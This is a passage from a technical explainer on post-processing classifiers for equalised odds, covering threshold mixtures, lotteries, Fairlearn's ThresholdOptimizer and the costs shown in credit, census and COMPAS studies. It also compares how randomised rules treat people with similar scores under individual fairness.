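All three rules approve 560 repayers and 60 defaulters on average, so an auditor who looked only at error rates could not tell them apart. But the rules affect applicants very differently. The score-blind lottery refuses one in seven people in the top band and approves a few in the bottom band. Mixing the three thresholds limits the lottery to people with middling scores, but gives those in the 600s a much lower chance of a loan than the score-blind lottery does.

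### Changing as few decisions as possible

The points a score-blind lottery can reach depend on the base rule's threshold. At an FPR of 0.30, it can reach a TPR of at most 0.61 from a threshold of 700 and at most 0.48 from a threshold of 500, both short of 0.70. Jiang and Dobriban criticise an earlier method by Brian Hsu and colleagues on these grounds, because it in effect fixed each group's threshold at its median score before flipping labels.

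Their own method searches for the base rule that leads to the fewest changed decisions. The candidates are all the points on the upper edge of the group's attainable region, and each of these is either a single threshold or a mixture of two neighbouring ones. For each candidate, the computer solves for the lottery that reaches the target, discards the candidate if any probability falls outside the range from 0 to 1, and calculates the expected share of decisions that the lottery changes. If the base rule approves a share r of the group, that share is

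changed = r × (1 − p₁) + (1 − r) × p₀

The two terms count approvals that become rejections and rejections that become approvals. With a threshold of 600, r is 0.70, and the share is 0.70 × 0.14 + 0.30 × 0.06 = 0.116, or 116 decisions per 1,000.

A mixed base rule does better by this measure. If the lender uses a threshold of 600 with probability 8/15 and 700 otherwise, the group is at about (0.21, 0.66). The lender then keeps every approval and approves 2 in 17 of the people the base rule rejected. This reaches the target by changing only 51 decisions per 1,000. Once the target is set, the computer can search each group separately, so 40 intersectional groups are no harder to handle than 40 separate groups.

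The figure of 51 leaves out the randomness in the base rule. Compared with a plain threshold of 600, the mixed rule changes 151 decisions per 1,000 on average, more than the 116 changed by the score-blind lottery. When the target lies on the upper edge of the region, Jiang and Dobriban count zero changes, even if the lender has to choose randomly between two thresholds to reach it. A lender that wants to change as few of its existing decisions as possible would have to count changes from those decisions instead. Jiang and Dobriban do not argue that minimising changes is the right aim, and they leave that choice to the method's users. They also suggest that future methods could restrict the randomness to part of the population.

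### What Fairlearn does

Fairlearn's post-processing tool, ThresholdOptimizer, combines a mixture of thresholds with a score-blind lottery. It first selects the common point by going through a grid of FPRs, 1,000 steps by default. Then, for each group, it finds the point on the upper edge of the attainable region directly above the common point, which may require a mixture of two thresholds. Finally it moves the group straight down. For a share of people that Fairlearn calls `p_ignore`, the software disregards the score and gives a positive decision with a fixed probability, `prediction_constant`. The constant equals the common FPR, so the lottery lowers the TPR and leaves the FPR where it was. Each person's chance of a positive decision is

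p_ignore × prediction_constant + (1 − p_ignore) × (chance under the mixed thresholds)

For the lender with four bands and a target of (0.30, 0.70), this gives a `p_ignore` of 0.2 and a constant of 0.3, the same score-blind lottery as in the table above.

Fairlearn's user guide applies the tool to the hospital data with six race categories, where a positive decision means predicting that a patient will be readmitted. The constant is 0.511 for every group, but the share of people whose score the tool ignores varies widely between groups. The chances in the table follow from the formula.

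| Group | Share whose score is ignored | Chance of a positive prediction with the lowest score | Chance with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.445 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Hispanic | 0.311 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| African American | 0.107 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Caucasian | 0.071 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | 0.000 | 0 | 1 |

The score predicts readmission best for Asian patients, so the tool has to move furthest below their ROC curve, which it does by ignoring the score for almost half of them. An Asian patient with the lowest possible score still has a 23% chance of a positive prediction, while a patient in the "Other" category with that score has no chance of one. According to the documentation, such a baseline chance is unacceptable in some applications.

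Another open-source Python package, error-parity, has a similar design. According to its *Core concepts*, it mixes at most two thresholds and adds a random classifier on the diagonal if necessary. That random classifier is itself a mixture of accepting everyone and rejecting everyone, so both packages may combine four fixed rules when three would be enough.

The extra lottery simplifies the calculation, because the software only has to move each group vertically. Equalised odds does not require this lottery. With a fine enough score, mixing two well-chosen thresholds would bring the Asian patients to the common point, and those with the lowest scores would have no chance of a positive prediction.

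## Which common error rates are best, and what they cost

The common point has to lie in every group's attainable region, so the highest TPR that all groups can reach at a given FPR is the lowest of the groups' maximum TPRs. Across all FPRs, these values form a boundary. A lender has no reason to choose a point below it, because raising the TPR at the same FPR approves more repayers and no more defaulters. Hardt and colleagues describe this boundary, the pointwise minimum of the groups' ROC curves, as in effect the ROC curve of equalised odds. If a group's curve dips below the upper edge of its convex hull, that edge replaces the curve.

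Suppose a lender divides applicants by sex and into two age bands, which gives four groups. The score takes only a few values, so each group's attainable region is a polygon. The table gives each polygon's corners other than (0, 0) and (1, 1). All figures are invented.

| Group | Corner for the stricter threshold | Corner for the looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| G1, men aged 40 and over | (0.10, 0.60) | (0.30, 0.85) |
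| G2, women aged 40 and over | (0.10, 0.55) | (0.30, 0.80) |
| G3, men under 40 | (0.20, 0.60) | (0.40, 0.80) |
| G4, women under 40 | (0.05, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.70) |

G3 has the lowest ceiling at first. Its upper edge leaves the origin with a slope of 3, while the others start with slopes between 5.5 and 8. G4's edge flattens early and crosses G3's where

3 × FPR = 0.40 + (6/7) × (FPR − 0.05)

The solution is an FPR of 1/6 and a TPR of 1/2. From there to (1, 1), G4 has the lowest ceiling. The boundary therefore consists of straight segments joining (0, 0), (1/6, 1/2), (0.40, 0.70) and (1, 1), with slopes of 3, 6/7 and 1/2. G1 and G2 do not affect it.

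At an FPR of 0.05, the lender can approve 40% of repayers in G4, compared with 30% in G1 and 15% in G3. The score predicts G4 worst only at looser thresholds.

### Costs and base rates pick the point

To choose among the points on the boundary, the lender needs to know what its mistakes cost. Let c_FP be the cost of lending to someone who defaults and c_FN the cost of refusing someone who would repay. The expected loss per applicant is

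loss = FPR × c_FP × P(Y = 0) + (1 − TPR) × c_FN × P(Y = 1)

where P(Y = 1) is the share of all applicants who would repay. Jiang and Dobriban give a more general version, a sum over groups in which each group has its own rates, size and share of repayers. When every group has the same FPR and TPR, the sum reduces to the formula above. Group sizes then matter only through their effect on the overall repayment rate. (The version in Hardt and colleagues omits P(Y = 0) and P(Y = 1), so it is correct only if the costs already include them.)

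Points with equal loss lie on a straight line with slope

s = (c_FP × P(Y = 0)) / (c_FN × P(Y = 1))

Moving the line up and to the left reduces the loss, so the best common point is the last one the line touches before it leaves the shared region. If the region is a polygon, this point is a corner, unless the line is parallel to an edge, in which case every point on that edge is equally good.

| Equal-cost slope s | Best common point in the example |
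|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | (1, 1), approve everyone |
| Between 1/2 and 6/7 | (0.40, 0.70) |
| Between 6/7 and 3 | (1/6, 1/2) |
| Above 3 | (0, 0), reject everyone |

If the two mistakes cost the same and half of the applicants would repay, s is 1 and the best point is (1/6, 1/2).

If a default costs four times as much as a refused repayer, s is 4 and the lender does best under equalised odds to reject everyone. Without that requirement, it would reject everyone only in G3, where even the best applicants are too risky. Suppose each group has 500 repayers and 500 defaulters, a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 4. Using the stricter threshold, the lender would earn 100 units from G1, 75 from G2 and 100 from G4. Under equalised odds it cannot make a profit, because G3 cannot achieve any pair of error rates that would be profitable in the other three groups.

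Finding the best point takes little computation. Each group's upper edge is concave, and so is the minimum of several such edges. The loss along the boundary therefore falls to a single minimum and then rises, although it may be flat at the bottom. Hardt and colleagues use ternary search, which compares the loss at two FPRs, discards the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeats. When the regions are polygons, the problem is also a linear program. With exact equalised odds, it has two unknowns, the common FPR and TPR, and one inequality for each upper edge, or 12 in this example.

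### Why the closest point to (0, 1) can be the wrong choice

Small and colleagues choose the common point closest to (0, 1), the same rule they use for crossings. This is convenient because the lender does not have to estimate any costs. In the example, the rule gives a point at about (0.318, 0.629), where the lender makes the wrong decision for 34.4% of applicants, compared with 33.3% at (1/6, 1/2).

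The difference is small when both kinds of mistake cost the same, but the distance rule picks the same point whatever they cost. If a default costs four times as much as a refused repayer, the loss at (0.318, 0.629) is equivalent to 821 refused repayers per 1,000 applicants, compared with 500 for rejecting everyone. The point closest to (0, 1) is optimal only for a lender whose equal-cost lines have a slope of exactly 6/7, and that lender would do equally well anywhere else on the same edge.

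### How the four groups fare

The next table compares three policies for groups of equal size, again with equal costs and half of each group repaying. Under the first policy, the lender chooses the best threshold for each group without any fairness requirement. Under equal opportunity, the best common TPR is 0.70, and each group has the lowest FPR it can reach at that TPR.

| Group | Errors with no fairness requirement | Errors under equal opportunity | Errors under equalised odds |
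|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 22.5% | 24.0% | 33.3% |
| G2 | 25.0% | 26.0% | 33.3% |
| G3 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| G4 | 32.5% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| All applicants | 27.5% | 28.8% | 33.3% |

Equalised odds raises the overall error rate by 5.8 percentage points, and equal opportunity by 1.3. G1 loses most under equalised odds, but even G4, which started with the most errors, does slightly worse. G4's best point is (0.05, 0.40), which G3 cannot reach because its TPR at an FPR of 0.05 is at most 0.15. G4 cannot reach G3's best points, (0.20, 0.60) and (0.40, 0.80), so neither group's best points can be used as the common error rates.

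Hardt and colleagues write that a lender under equalised odds must classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group that is hardest to classify. When the groups' ROC curves cross, the result can be even worse, as it is here.

Members of G4 get more loans at the common point, even though the lender makes more errors in that group. The lender approves 50% of G4's repayers, compared with the 40% it would approve without the constraint. Its total errors rise because it also approves 17% of the group's defaulters instead of 5%. Repayers in the other three groups are approved less often. In G1, their approval rate falls from 85% to 50%.

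To put all four groups at (1/6, 1/2), the lender can use these chances of approval:

| Group | Above the stricter threshold | Between the thresholds | Below the looser threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 76.7% | 10% | 10% |
| G2 | 83.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| G3 | 83.3% | 0 | 0 |
| G4 | 100% | 33.3% | 0 |

In G1, for instance, the TPR is 0.60 × 0.767 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.50, and the FPR is 0.10 × 0.767 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.167.

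G3 and G4 need a lottery only because their scores are coarse. With a smooth score, a group whose curve forms the boundary at the chosen point can keep one fixed threshold. Small and colleagues found this in both case studies. In the credit data, Hispanic borrowers had the lowest curve at the chosen point and kept one threshold, while white, Black and Asian borrowers each got a lottery between two thresholds. In the COMPAS data, with race crossed with sex, African-American men kept one threshold and the other three groups got lotteries.

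### Which group's score to improve

A lender can try to reduce the error rate under equalised odds by predicting better, but this helps only in groups that limit the choice of common point. A better score for G1 would not move the boundary. Raising G4's curve to the level of G2's would reduce the error rate for everyone from 33.3% to 30%. The same improvement in G3 alone would reduce it only to 32.7%, because G4 would still limit the choice. Improving both would reduce it to 25%.

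Group size does not affect the common point here. If G4 were 1% of the applicants and half of them still repaid, the common point and the error rate of the other 99% would be the same. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage. A lender that only maximises profit has little reason to study a small group, but under equalised odds a poorly predicted small group is expensive for the whole business. They argue that this moves the burden of uncertainty from the group to the lender, which can reduce it. In the example, though, creditworthy applicants in G1, G2 and G3 bear part of that burden until the lender improves its score.

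Dividing people into finer groups usually lowers the boundary, because the minimum is taken over more curves. But it can raise the boundary when scores mean different things in different subgroups. Suppose older women who repay all score 600 and those who default all score 500, while for younger women the scores are 500 and 400. No single rule for all women can separate repayers from defaulters, but a separate threshold for each age band separates them perfectly. If a given score corresponds to the same chance of repayment in both subgroups, splitting them cannot raise the boundary.

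### When repayment rates differ

In the four-group example, every group repays at the same rate, so the whole cost comes from differences between the ROC curves. Differences in repayment rates also create a cost, even if the curves coincide, because a lender free to treat each group separately would use a different equal-cost slope for each. If both kinds of error cost the same, the slope is 1 in a group where half repay and 1/4 in a group where 80% repay. The lender would choose a more lenient point on the curve for the second group, which equalised odds forbids.

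A simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) isolates this effect. It has 20,000 people in two groups of equal size, and the signal behind the score separates positive from negative outcomes equally well in both. One fixed threshold per group can therefore equalise the error rates without a lottery. Equalising them still lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%. The high-risk label also became much less informative in one group, where the share of people labelled high-risk who really had the predicted outcome fell from 68.5% to 53.9%.

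Differing repayment rates also mean that groups at the same point can have different overall error rates. At (1/6, 1/2), the lender makes the wrong decision for 43% of a group in which 80% repay, but for only 23% of a group in which 20% repay, because it refuses half of all repayers and the first group has many more of them. The difference disappears only where the TPR equals 1 − FPR, because repayers and defaulters then face the same chance of a wrong decision. The common point that Small and colleagues used for the credit data must have been close to this, as accuracy was 82.4% for white borrowers, 81.5% for Black borrowers and 82.5% for Asian borrowers.

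### The 2016 credit study

Hardt and colleagues were the first to estimate what equalised odds would cost a lender, using the credit scores of four racial groups described earlier. They started from a score of 620, a common cut-off for the best loan terms in the United States. At that score, 18% of people defaulted on at least one account within 18 to 24 months. They assumed that a lender breaks even at this level of risk, so the gain from 82 people who repay equals the loss from 18 who default. A false positive therefore costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a false negative.

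They then calculated the highest profit the lender could make under five policies.

| Policy | What the lender must equalise | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group has its own most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | The threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The TPR | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | The TPR and the FPR | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The approval rate | 69.8% |

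Equalised odds costs the lender 19.8% of its maximum profit, nearly three times as much as equal opportunity does. Hardt and colleagues attribute the gap to the score's greater accuracy for white borrowers. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use that accuracy to turn away more white defaulters. Equalised odds does not allow this, because white defaulters would then be less likely to get a loan than defaulters in other groups. The lender therefore lends more cautiously, and borrowers of every race who would repay are slightly less likely to get a loan.

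The race-blind policy cost the lender almost nothing, but Black borrowers who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify under it than white or Asian borrowers who would have.

The 80.2% figure is not a forecast for a real bank. Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account because the higher default rate makes the difference between equalised odds and equal opportunity easier to see. The chance of default on a particular new loan at a score of 620 was only about 2%. The result also depends on the assumed break-even point and covers race alone. Crossing race with sex would have required a point that eight groups could reach instead of four.

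### Costs measured in other data

In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) measured how much accuracy is lost when equalised odds is applied to groups defined by both race and sex. The models used data from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, to predict income, employment, public health coverage and whether people had moved house. Across 560 combinations of task, data split and random seed, thresholds chosen for equalised odds lowered both overall accuracy and the accuracy of the worst-predicted group by an average of 13.3 percentage points.

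Plain accuracy probably overstates the loss. When most people have the same outcome, a model can score well by predicting that outcome for nearly everyone, and moving to common error rates gives up this advantage. Tomar therefore repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR. The loss was then 5.7 points for the whole population and 3.2 for the worst-predicted group. The four-group example shows the same pattern, with losses of 5.8 and 0.8 points, because all groups again have to move into the region they share. Tomar describes the result as levelling down, which some scholars reject on moral grounds.

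Other experiments found much smaller losses of accuracy. Jiang and Dobriban tested a method by Xian and Zhao on census income data with five groups, allowing differences of about 5 percentage points in the error rates. Accuracy fell only from 79% to 78%. It fell to 69% when Jiang and Dobriban used their own method to impose demographic parity as well as predictive parity, which requires that positive decisions be correct equally often in every group. The one-point loss is hard to compare with Tomar's 13-point loss, because Tomar's main results used logistic regression, a simpler model than Jiang and Dobriban's neural network, and covered more groups and more tasks. Allowing small differences in the error rates also makes the requirement easier to meet.

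*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises two further findings. Corbett-Davies and Goel showed in 2018 that a fairness constraint reduces accuracy only slightly when the protected attribute adds little to what the other features already predict, but substantially when it adds a lot. Rodolfa and colleagues found in 2021 that post-processing usually reduced accuracy only slightly in criminal justice, education and housing programmes. A lender would need to check its own groups' ROC curves before relying on either finding, because one unusual curve is enough to lower the boundary for every group.

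### When a different method could do better

All these costs assume that the lender keeps its existing score. A model trained with equalised odds in mind might reach a better common point. As explained earlier, no model can do better if the existing score is already the true probability of repayment given everything in the applicant's record, including the group. No real score is that good, so Hardt and colleagues also proved a version of this result for scores close to that probability.

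They measure closeness as follows. Take a group, an outcome and a threshold, and compare the share of people above the threshold under the real score with the share under the true probability. The largest such difference, over all groups, both outcomes and all thresholds, is the distance d. If no mistake costs more than 1, then

loss with the real score ≤ lowest possible loss under equalised odds + 2√2 × d

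The second term on the right is the most a lender can lose by post-processing its score instead of using the best rule of any kind that satisfies equalised odds.

The proof starts from the best common point for the true probability, (x, y), where x is the FPR and y is the TPR. If the lender uses the same mixture of thresholds with its real score, no group's FPR or TPR changes by more than d. The groups' points may no longer coincide, but the lender can still give every group the rates (x + d, y − d). If that point is below the diagonal, the lender can instead use a common point on the diagonal that is even closer to (x, y). The extra loss is at most d, a tighter limit than the published one, because the error rates among repayers and defaulters each increase by no more than d. This argument works for any number of groups.

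With d = 0.02, the published formula allows an extra loss of 0.057 per applicant, and the tighter limit allows 0.02. For intersectional groups, d depends on the group with the least accurate score, so a model can be close to the true probability for 11 of 12 groups and still have a large d.

The theorem compares the lender only with others who satisfy equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues stress that the resulting decisions may be poor, or much worse than the original ones, and they recommend post-processing only when better features and more data are unavailable.

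### Scores that contain too little within each group

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed cases in which post-processing fails badly. Half of the people in their main example repay. Group membership A matches the outcome slightly more often than another feature, X, does. Suppose A is right for 90% of people and X for 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The true probabilities of repayment are then:

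| Group | X = 1 | X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 97% | 69% |
| A = 0 | 31% | 3% |

A model trained to make as few yes-or-no mistakes as possible approves anyone whose chance is above 50%. So it approves everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, whatever their X. On the ROC plot, one group is at (1, 1) and the other at (0, 0). A lender with only these decisions to work from can reach only points on the diagonal, where half of all decisions are wrong. A rule that ignored A and followed X would satisfy equalised odds exactly, at (0.20, 0.80), with 20% of decisions wrong.

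The lender could have avoided this by keeping the probabilities. A threshold of 80% in the first group and 20% in the second approves exactly the people with X = 1. This agrees with the theorem, which applies to scores close to the true probability, not to yes-or-no decisions. Woodworth and colleagues note that the guarantee extends to other ways of training a score if the penalty for errors is strictly convex, meaning its curve has no straight sections. The hinge loss, a common penalty made of straight lines, fails in the same example.

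Their second example shows that producing a probability is not always enough. A linear model limited to one feature will use A, because A predicts better than X. The score is then 90% for everyone in the first group and 10% for everyone in the second. Within each group, the score gives no information about who will repay, so post-processing can again do no better than guessing. The distance d is 0.8 here, and the theorem's limit is above 2, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 1.

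Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers should account for equalised odds during training. They propose using part of the data to train a model under an approximate fairness constraint and the rest to correct its decisions with randomisation. However, they prove that training the best such yes-or-no model is computationally intractable in general, and suggest a weaker version of the criterion that is easier to train for.

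Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether such failures occur in practice. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, some ordinary and some built with five fairness methods that alter the data or the training. On each dataset they took the most accurate model, regardless of fairness, and post-processed it. The post-processed model matched or beat every other model they trained, at every level of disparity.

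Cruz and Hardt give two reasons why earlier comparisons often favoured the more complex methods. Some of those methods started from a more accurate model, and some satisfied the fairness criterion only approximately, while post-processing had to satisfy it exactly. To remove the first advantage, they chose new group thresholds for each fairness-trained model purely for accuracy, a step they call unprocessing. This showed how good the model's underlying scores were.

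Cruz and Hardt suggest that Woodworth's counterexamples did not appear because modern methods produce scores close to the true probability on tabular data, such as census or credit records. They did not test images or text, and their census experiments used race as the only protected attribute, with two or four large groups and hundreds of thousands of records or more. The finding is therefore good evidence for a lender with a strong model and a few large groups. It is weaker evidence for a lender with dozens of small intersectional groups, because the score is more likely to be far from the true probability in at least one of them.

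## How randomisation treats people with similar scores

Equalised odds constrains only each group's average rates, so a lender can satisfy it and still treat people with almost the same score very differently. Small and colleagues studied this problem in the credit data that Hardt and colleagues had used. Their starting point is fixed randomisation, which gives everyone in a group whose score lies between two thresholds the same chance of approval. On a score scale from 0 to 100, these rules put the four racial groups at a common point:

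| Group | No approvals below | Chance between the thresholds | Certain approval from |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 50% | 50 |
| Black | 23.5 | 97.2% | 85 |
| Asian | 35.5 | 72.8% | 49 |
| Hispanic | 30 | No lottery | 30 |

Between the thresholds, the lender ignores the score. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of getting a loan, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. A small difference in score matters much more at the lower threshold, where a white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance of a loan despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as one with 25.

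The rule for Black applicants is close to a single threshold at 23.5, where the chance of approval rises from 0 to 97.2%. The remaining 2.8% chance of refusal applies up to a score of 85, so a Black applicant who scores 84 can be refused at random, while a white applicant who scores 50 is certain to be approved.

### Jumps and the Lipschitz condition

Individual fairness is the principle that decision-makers should treat similar people similarly. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in 2012. If c(x) is person x's chance of a positive decision and d(x₁, x₂) is the distance between two people, then

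|c(x₁) − c(x₂)| ≤ L × d(x₁, x₂)

A Lipschitz condition limits how fast the chance of approval may change with the score, and the constant L sets that limit. With L = 0.02 per point of credit score, the chances of approval for two applicants five points apart may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

No finite L is large enough for a rule with a jump. White applicants scoring 24.99 and 25 differ by 0.01 in their scores and 50 percentage points in their chances, so L must be at least 50. A gap of 0.001 would require an L of at least 500, and the required L grows without limit as the gap shrinks.

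Even without randomisation, a single fixed threshold treats people with similar scores differently, because the chance of a positive decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Fixed randomisation splits that jump into two smaller ones. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that fixed thresholds also violate individual fairness when people can improve their features through effort, as students do when they take up activities to impress a college. People far below the threshold do not try, because success is not worth the effort they would need. The jump then occurs at the score where trying becomes worthwhile, and people on either side of that score differ in the effort they make as well as in the decisions they get.

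The condition also depends on how the lender measures distance. Small and colleagues assume that the lender cannot see the score's inputs, so they control only how fast the chance of approval changes with the score. If the chance changes by at most L₁ per point of score, and the score by at most L₂ per unit of difference between two people's records, the chance changes by at most L₁ × L₂ per unit of difference in the records. A gradual decision rule can therefore still treat people with similar records very differently if their scores are far apart. Small and colleagues also treat people from different protected groups as too different to compare, so their version of individual fairness does not limit how much the chance can differ between a Black and a white applicant with otherwise identical files.

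One argument is that a small change in a score should never greatly change someone's chances, because scores contain errors. In a case cited in support, a parole board wrongly denied parole to a Mr Rodriguez after a mistake in his risk assessment.

### Chances open to one group only

Small and colleagues also object that no white applicant can ever have a 97.2% chance of a loan, and no Black applicant a 50% chance. They propose a criterion called equalised individual odds. For every score r in group a, there must be a score r′ in group b such that

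c_a(r) = c_b(r′)

Every group must therefore have access to the same set of chances, though not at the same scores.

They describe this as a relatively weak notion of fairness, and it is weaker than it may look. A lender with a fixed threshold of 30 for one group and 90 for another satisfies it, because the only chances in either group are 0 and 1. With fixed randomisation, a lender could often satisfy it for groups that have lotteries by choosing each group's two thresholds so that they require the same chance between them in every such group. The Lipschitz condition is much harder to meet.

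### Replacing the steps with a curve

Under preferential randomisation, the chance of a positive decision rises continuously from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one and never falls as the score rises. The simplest of Small and colleagues' curves consists of two straight lines. Let t₀ and t₁ be the thresholds, and let p be a number between 0 and 1. The lines meet at the score

τ = t₀ + (1 − p) × (t₁ − t₀)

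where the chance is p. At any score r, the chance is

c(r) = 0, if r < t₀

c(r) = p × (r − t₀) / ((1 − p) × (t₁ − t₀)), if t₀ ≤ r < τ

c(r) = 1 − (1 − p) × (t₁ − r) / (p × (t₁ − t₀)), if τ ≤ r < t₁

c(r) = 1, if r ≥ t₁

(These are the formulas in the paper's appendix. The main text misprints them.)

If p is 1/2, the two lines form one straight line. A larger p makes the chance rise steeply at first and then more gently, and a smaller p does the reverse. The maximum slope is the larger of

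p / ((1 − p) × (t₁ − t₀)) and (1 − p) / (p × (t₁ − t₀))

and this is the smallest L that satisfies the Lipschitz condition on the score scale.

For white applicants, Small and colleagues set t₀ = 9.5, t₁ = 52 and p = 0.348. The lines meet at a score of 37.2. Each extra point of score raises the chance by 1.3 percentage points below 37.2 and by 4.4 above it. An applicant with a score of 25 now has a 19% chance, and one with 49.5 has an 89% chance. The chance for someone with 24.5 is less than one percentage point lower than for someone with 25.

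Small and colleagues also built curves from quadratic, cubic and fourth-order polynomials. The fourth-order curve has no corners and levels off at both thresholds, but it rises throughout only if p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Depending on the curve, a white applicant who scores 49.5 is 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as one who scores 25.

Each of these curves still describes a randomised threshold. An applicant with score r passes if the lender draws a threshold of r or lower, so c(r) is the probability of that happening. Fixed randomisation draws one of two thresholds, while preferential randomisation draws from a continuous range. The curve is steepest where the lender is most likely to draw a threshold.

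### Why the thresholds have to be refitted

Small and colleagues chose the joining point τ so that the area under the curve between the thresholds stays the same. Fixed randomisation gives a rectangle of area p × (t₁ − t₀). The two lines give a triangle of area ½ × p × (1 − p) × (t₁ − t₀) and a trapezium of area ½ × p × (1 + p) × (t₁ − t₀), which add up to the same amount.

They write in their appendix that this preserves group fairness. That is true only if repayers and defaulters are both spread evenly over the scores. In practice, repayers are more common near the upper threshold and defaulters near the lower one, so a rising curve with the same area approves more repayers and fewer defaulters.

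For the lender with four score bands, thresholds of 500 and 700 with a fixed 0.4 chance of approval between them put the group at (0.30, 0.68). If the lender keeps these thresholds but switches to the two lines with p = 0.4, and people are spread evenly within each band, the average chance of approval is 0.17 in the 500s and 0.63 in the 600s. The lender then approves 400 + 152 + 20 = 572 of the 800 repayers and about 20 + 25 + 10 = 55 of the 200 defaulters, which moves the group to about (0.28, 0.72). This point is better for the lender, but it breaks equalised odds because the other groups are still at (0.30, 0.68).

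The lender therefore has to find new values of t₀, t₁ and p for each group, as Small and colleagues did in their case studies. If a group's ROC curve bulges above the straight line joining the ROC points of its two old thresholds, spreading the draw over the scores between those thresholds puts the group above that line. The common point lies on the line, so the lender has to spread the draw beyond at least one of the old thresholds to reach it.

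Some people whose result was certain therefore now depend on chance. White applicants with scores from 9.5 to 25 had no chance of a loan under fixed randomisation and now have a chance of up to 19%. Those with scores between 50 and 52 lose their guarantee of approval.

### Results for credit and reoffending

The next table gives the refitted two-line curves for the credit data.

| Group | Chance starts to rise at | Lines meet at | Approval certain from | Maximum rise per point of score |
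|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5 | 37.2 (34.8%) | 52 | 4.4 percentage points |
| Black | 20.5 | 24.2 (83.0%) | 42.5 | 22.2 percentage points |
| Asian | 33.5 | 38.9 (80.6%) | 61.5 | 14.8 percentage points |
| Hispanic | No curve | No curve | 30 | Jump from 0 to 100% |

The equalised-odds gap was 0.28 with the most accurate single threshold for each group. Fixed randomisation and all four kinds of curve reduced it to less than 0.0002. Each group's accuracy was between 0.003 percentage points lower and 0.016 percentage points higher with the curves than with fixed randomisation.

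A group's accuracy depends only on its FPR, its TPR and the share who repay, so any two rules that give a group the same FPR and TPR have the same accuracy for that group. The unchanged accuracy that Small and colleagues present as a strength of their method therefore follows from equalised odds itself. The tiny differences in accuracy come from imperfect fitting and are not evidence that curves predict better. The rules differ in which repayers and which defaulters get loans.

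In the COMPAS case study, a positive decision is a high-risk label. Under fixed randomisation, Caucasian men with scores from 24 to just below 41 had an 11.6% chance of receiving this label, although those at the top of the range were almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom. At 41, the chance jumped to 100%.

| Group | Fixed randomisation | Chance of the high-risk label at a score of 40 | Range of the two-line curve | Chance at 40 with the curve |
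|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian men | 11.6% from 24 to 41 | 12% | 20 to 43 | 46% |
| Caucasian women | 4.8% from 7 to 37 | 100% | 27 to 42 | 85% |
| African-American women | 93.0% from 35 to 58 | 93% | 23 to 42 | 78% |
| African-American men | Single threshold at 48 | 0 | Single threshold at 48 | 0 |

The initial gap across the four groups was 0.148, and every method reduced it below 0.0003. Accuracy stayed within 0.025 percentage points of its level under fixed randomisation.

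The curves that Small and colleagues fitted all had finite maximum slopes, but some were very steep. The maximum slopes ranged from 0.027 to 0.416 in the credit data and from 0.072 to 0.513 in the COMPAS data. At a slope of 0.513, one point of score can change a Caucasian woman's chance of the high-risk label by about 51 percentage points, a bigger jump than white loan applicants faced at a score of 25. Small and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees a finite slope but not a small one. The fourth-order curve had the lowest maximum slope in five of the six groups that had curves.

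For future work, they suggest looking for the smoothest curves, or for curves that leave the fewest people's results to chance. These aims conflict because a curve that rises from 0 to 1 between t₀ and t₁ must have a slope of at least 1/(t₁ − t₀) somewhere, and narrowing the range raises that minimum. On a scale of 0 to 100, no such curve can keep its slope below 0.01. They propose using the width of the range to measure how many people are affected, but a narrow range in a crowded part of the scale can contain more people than a wide one elsewhere. Jiang and Dobriban instead aim to change the fewest decisions, which can leave more people's results to chance.

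### The group with no room for a curve

Hispanic borrowers and African-American men kept a single threshold in these case studies. Their chance of a positive prediction jumps from 0 to 1 at that threshold, so the Lipschitz condition fails for them. Individual odds also fails, because these two groups can only receive a chance of 0 or 1, while the other groups can receive any chance in between. The claim that the method reconciles group and individual fairness holds only for the remaining groups.

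Better fitting would not help, because the common point lies on these groups' ROC curves and spreading their thresholds over a range would put them below it. To spread the threshold for every group, the lender would have to lower the common point, which would increase errors across all groups.

If the lender with four score bands replaced a threshold of 600 with an approval probability that rises in a straight line from 0 at a score of 550 to 1 at 650, the group would have a false positive rate (FPR) of about 0.31 and a true positive rate (TPR) of about 0.78. The group's ROC curve has a TPR of 0.81 at that FPR.

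Zuo and Khalili treat smoothness as a constraint from the start. They limit the density of the threshold's distribution, which is the same as limiting the slope of the curve, and search for the distribution with the fewest errors. To do this, they divide the range of possible thresholds into bins, with constant density in each, and solve a linear program. Constraints that equalise rates across groups fit into the same program. They write that it could handle equalised odds with slight changes, but their experiments with group constraints imposed only demographic parity between two groups.

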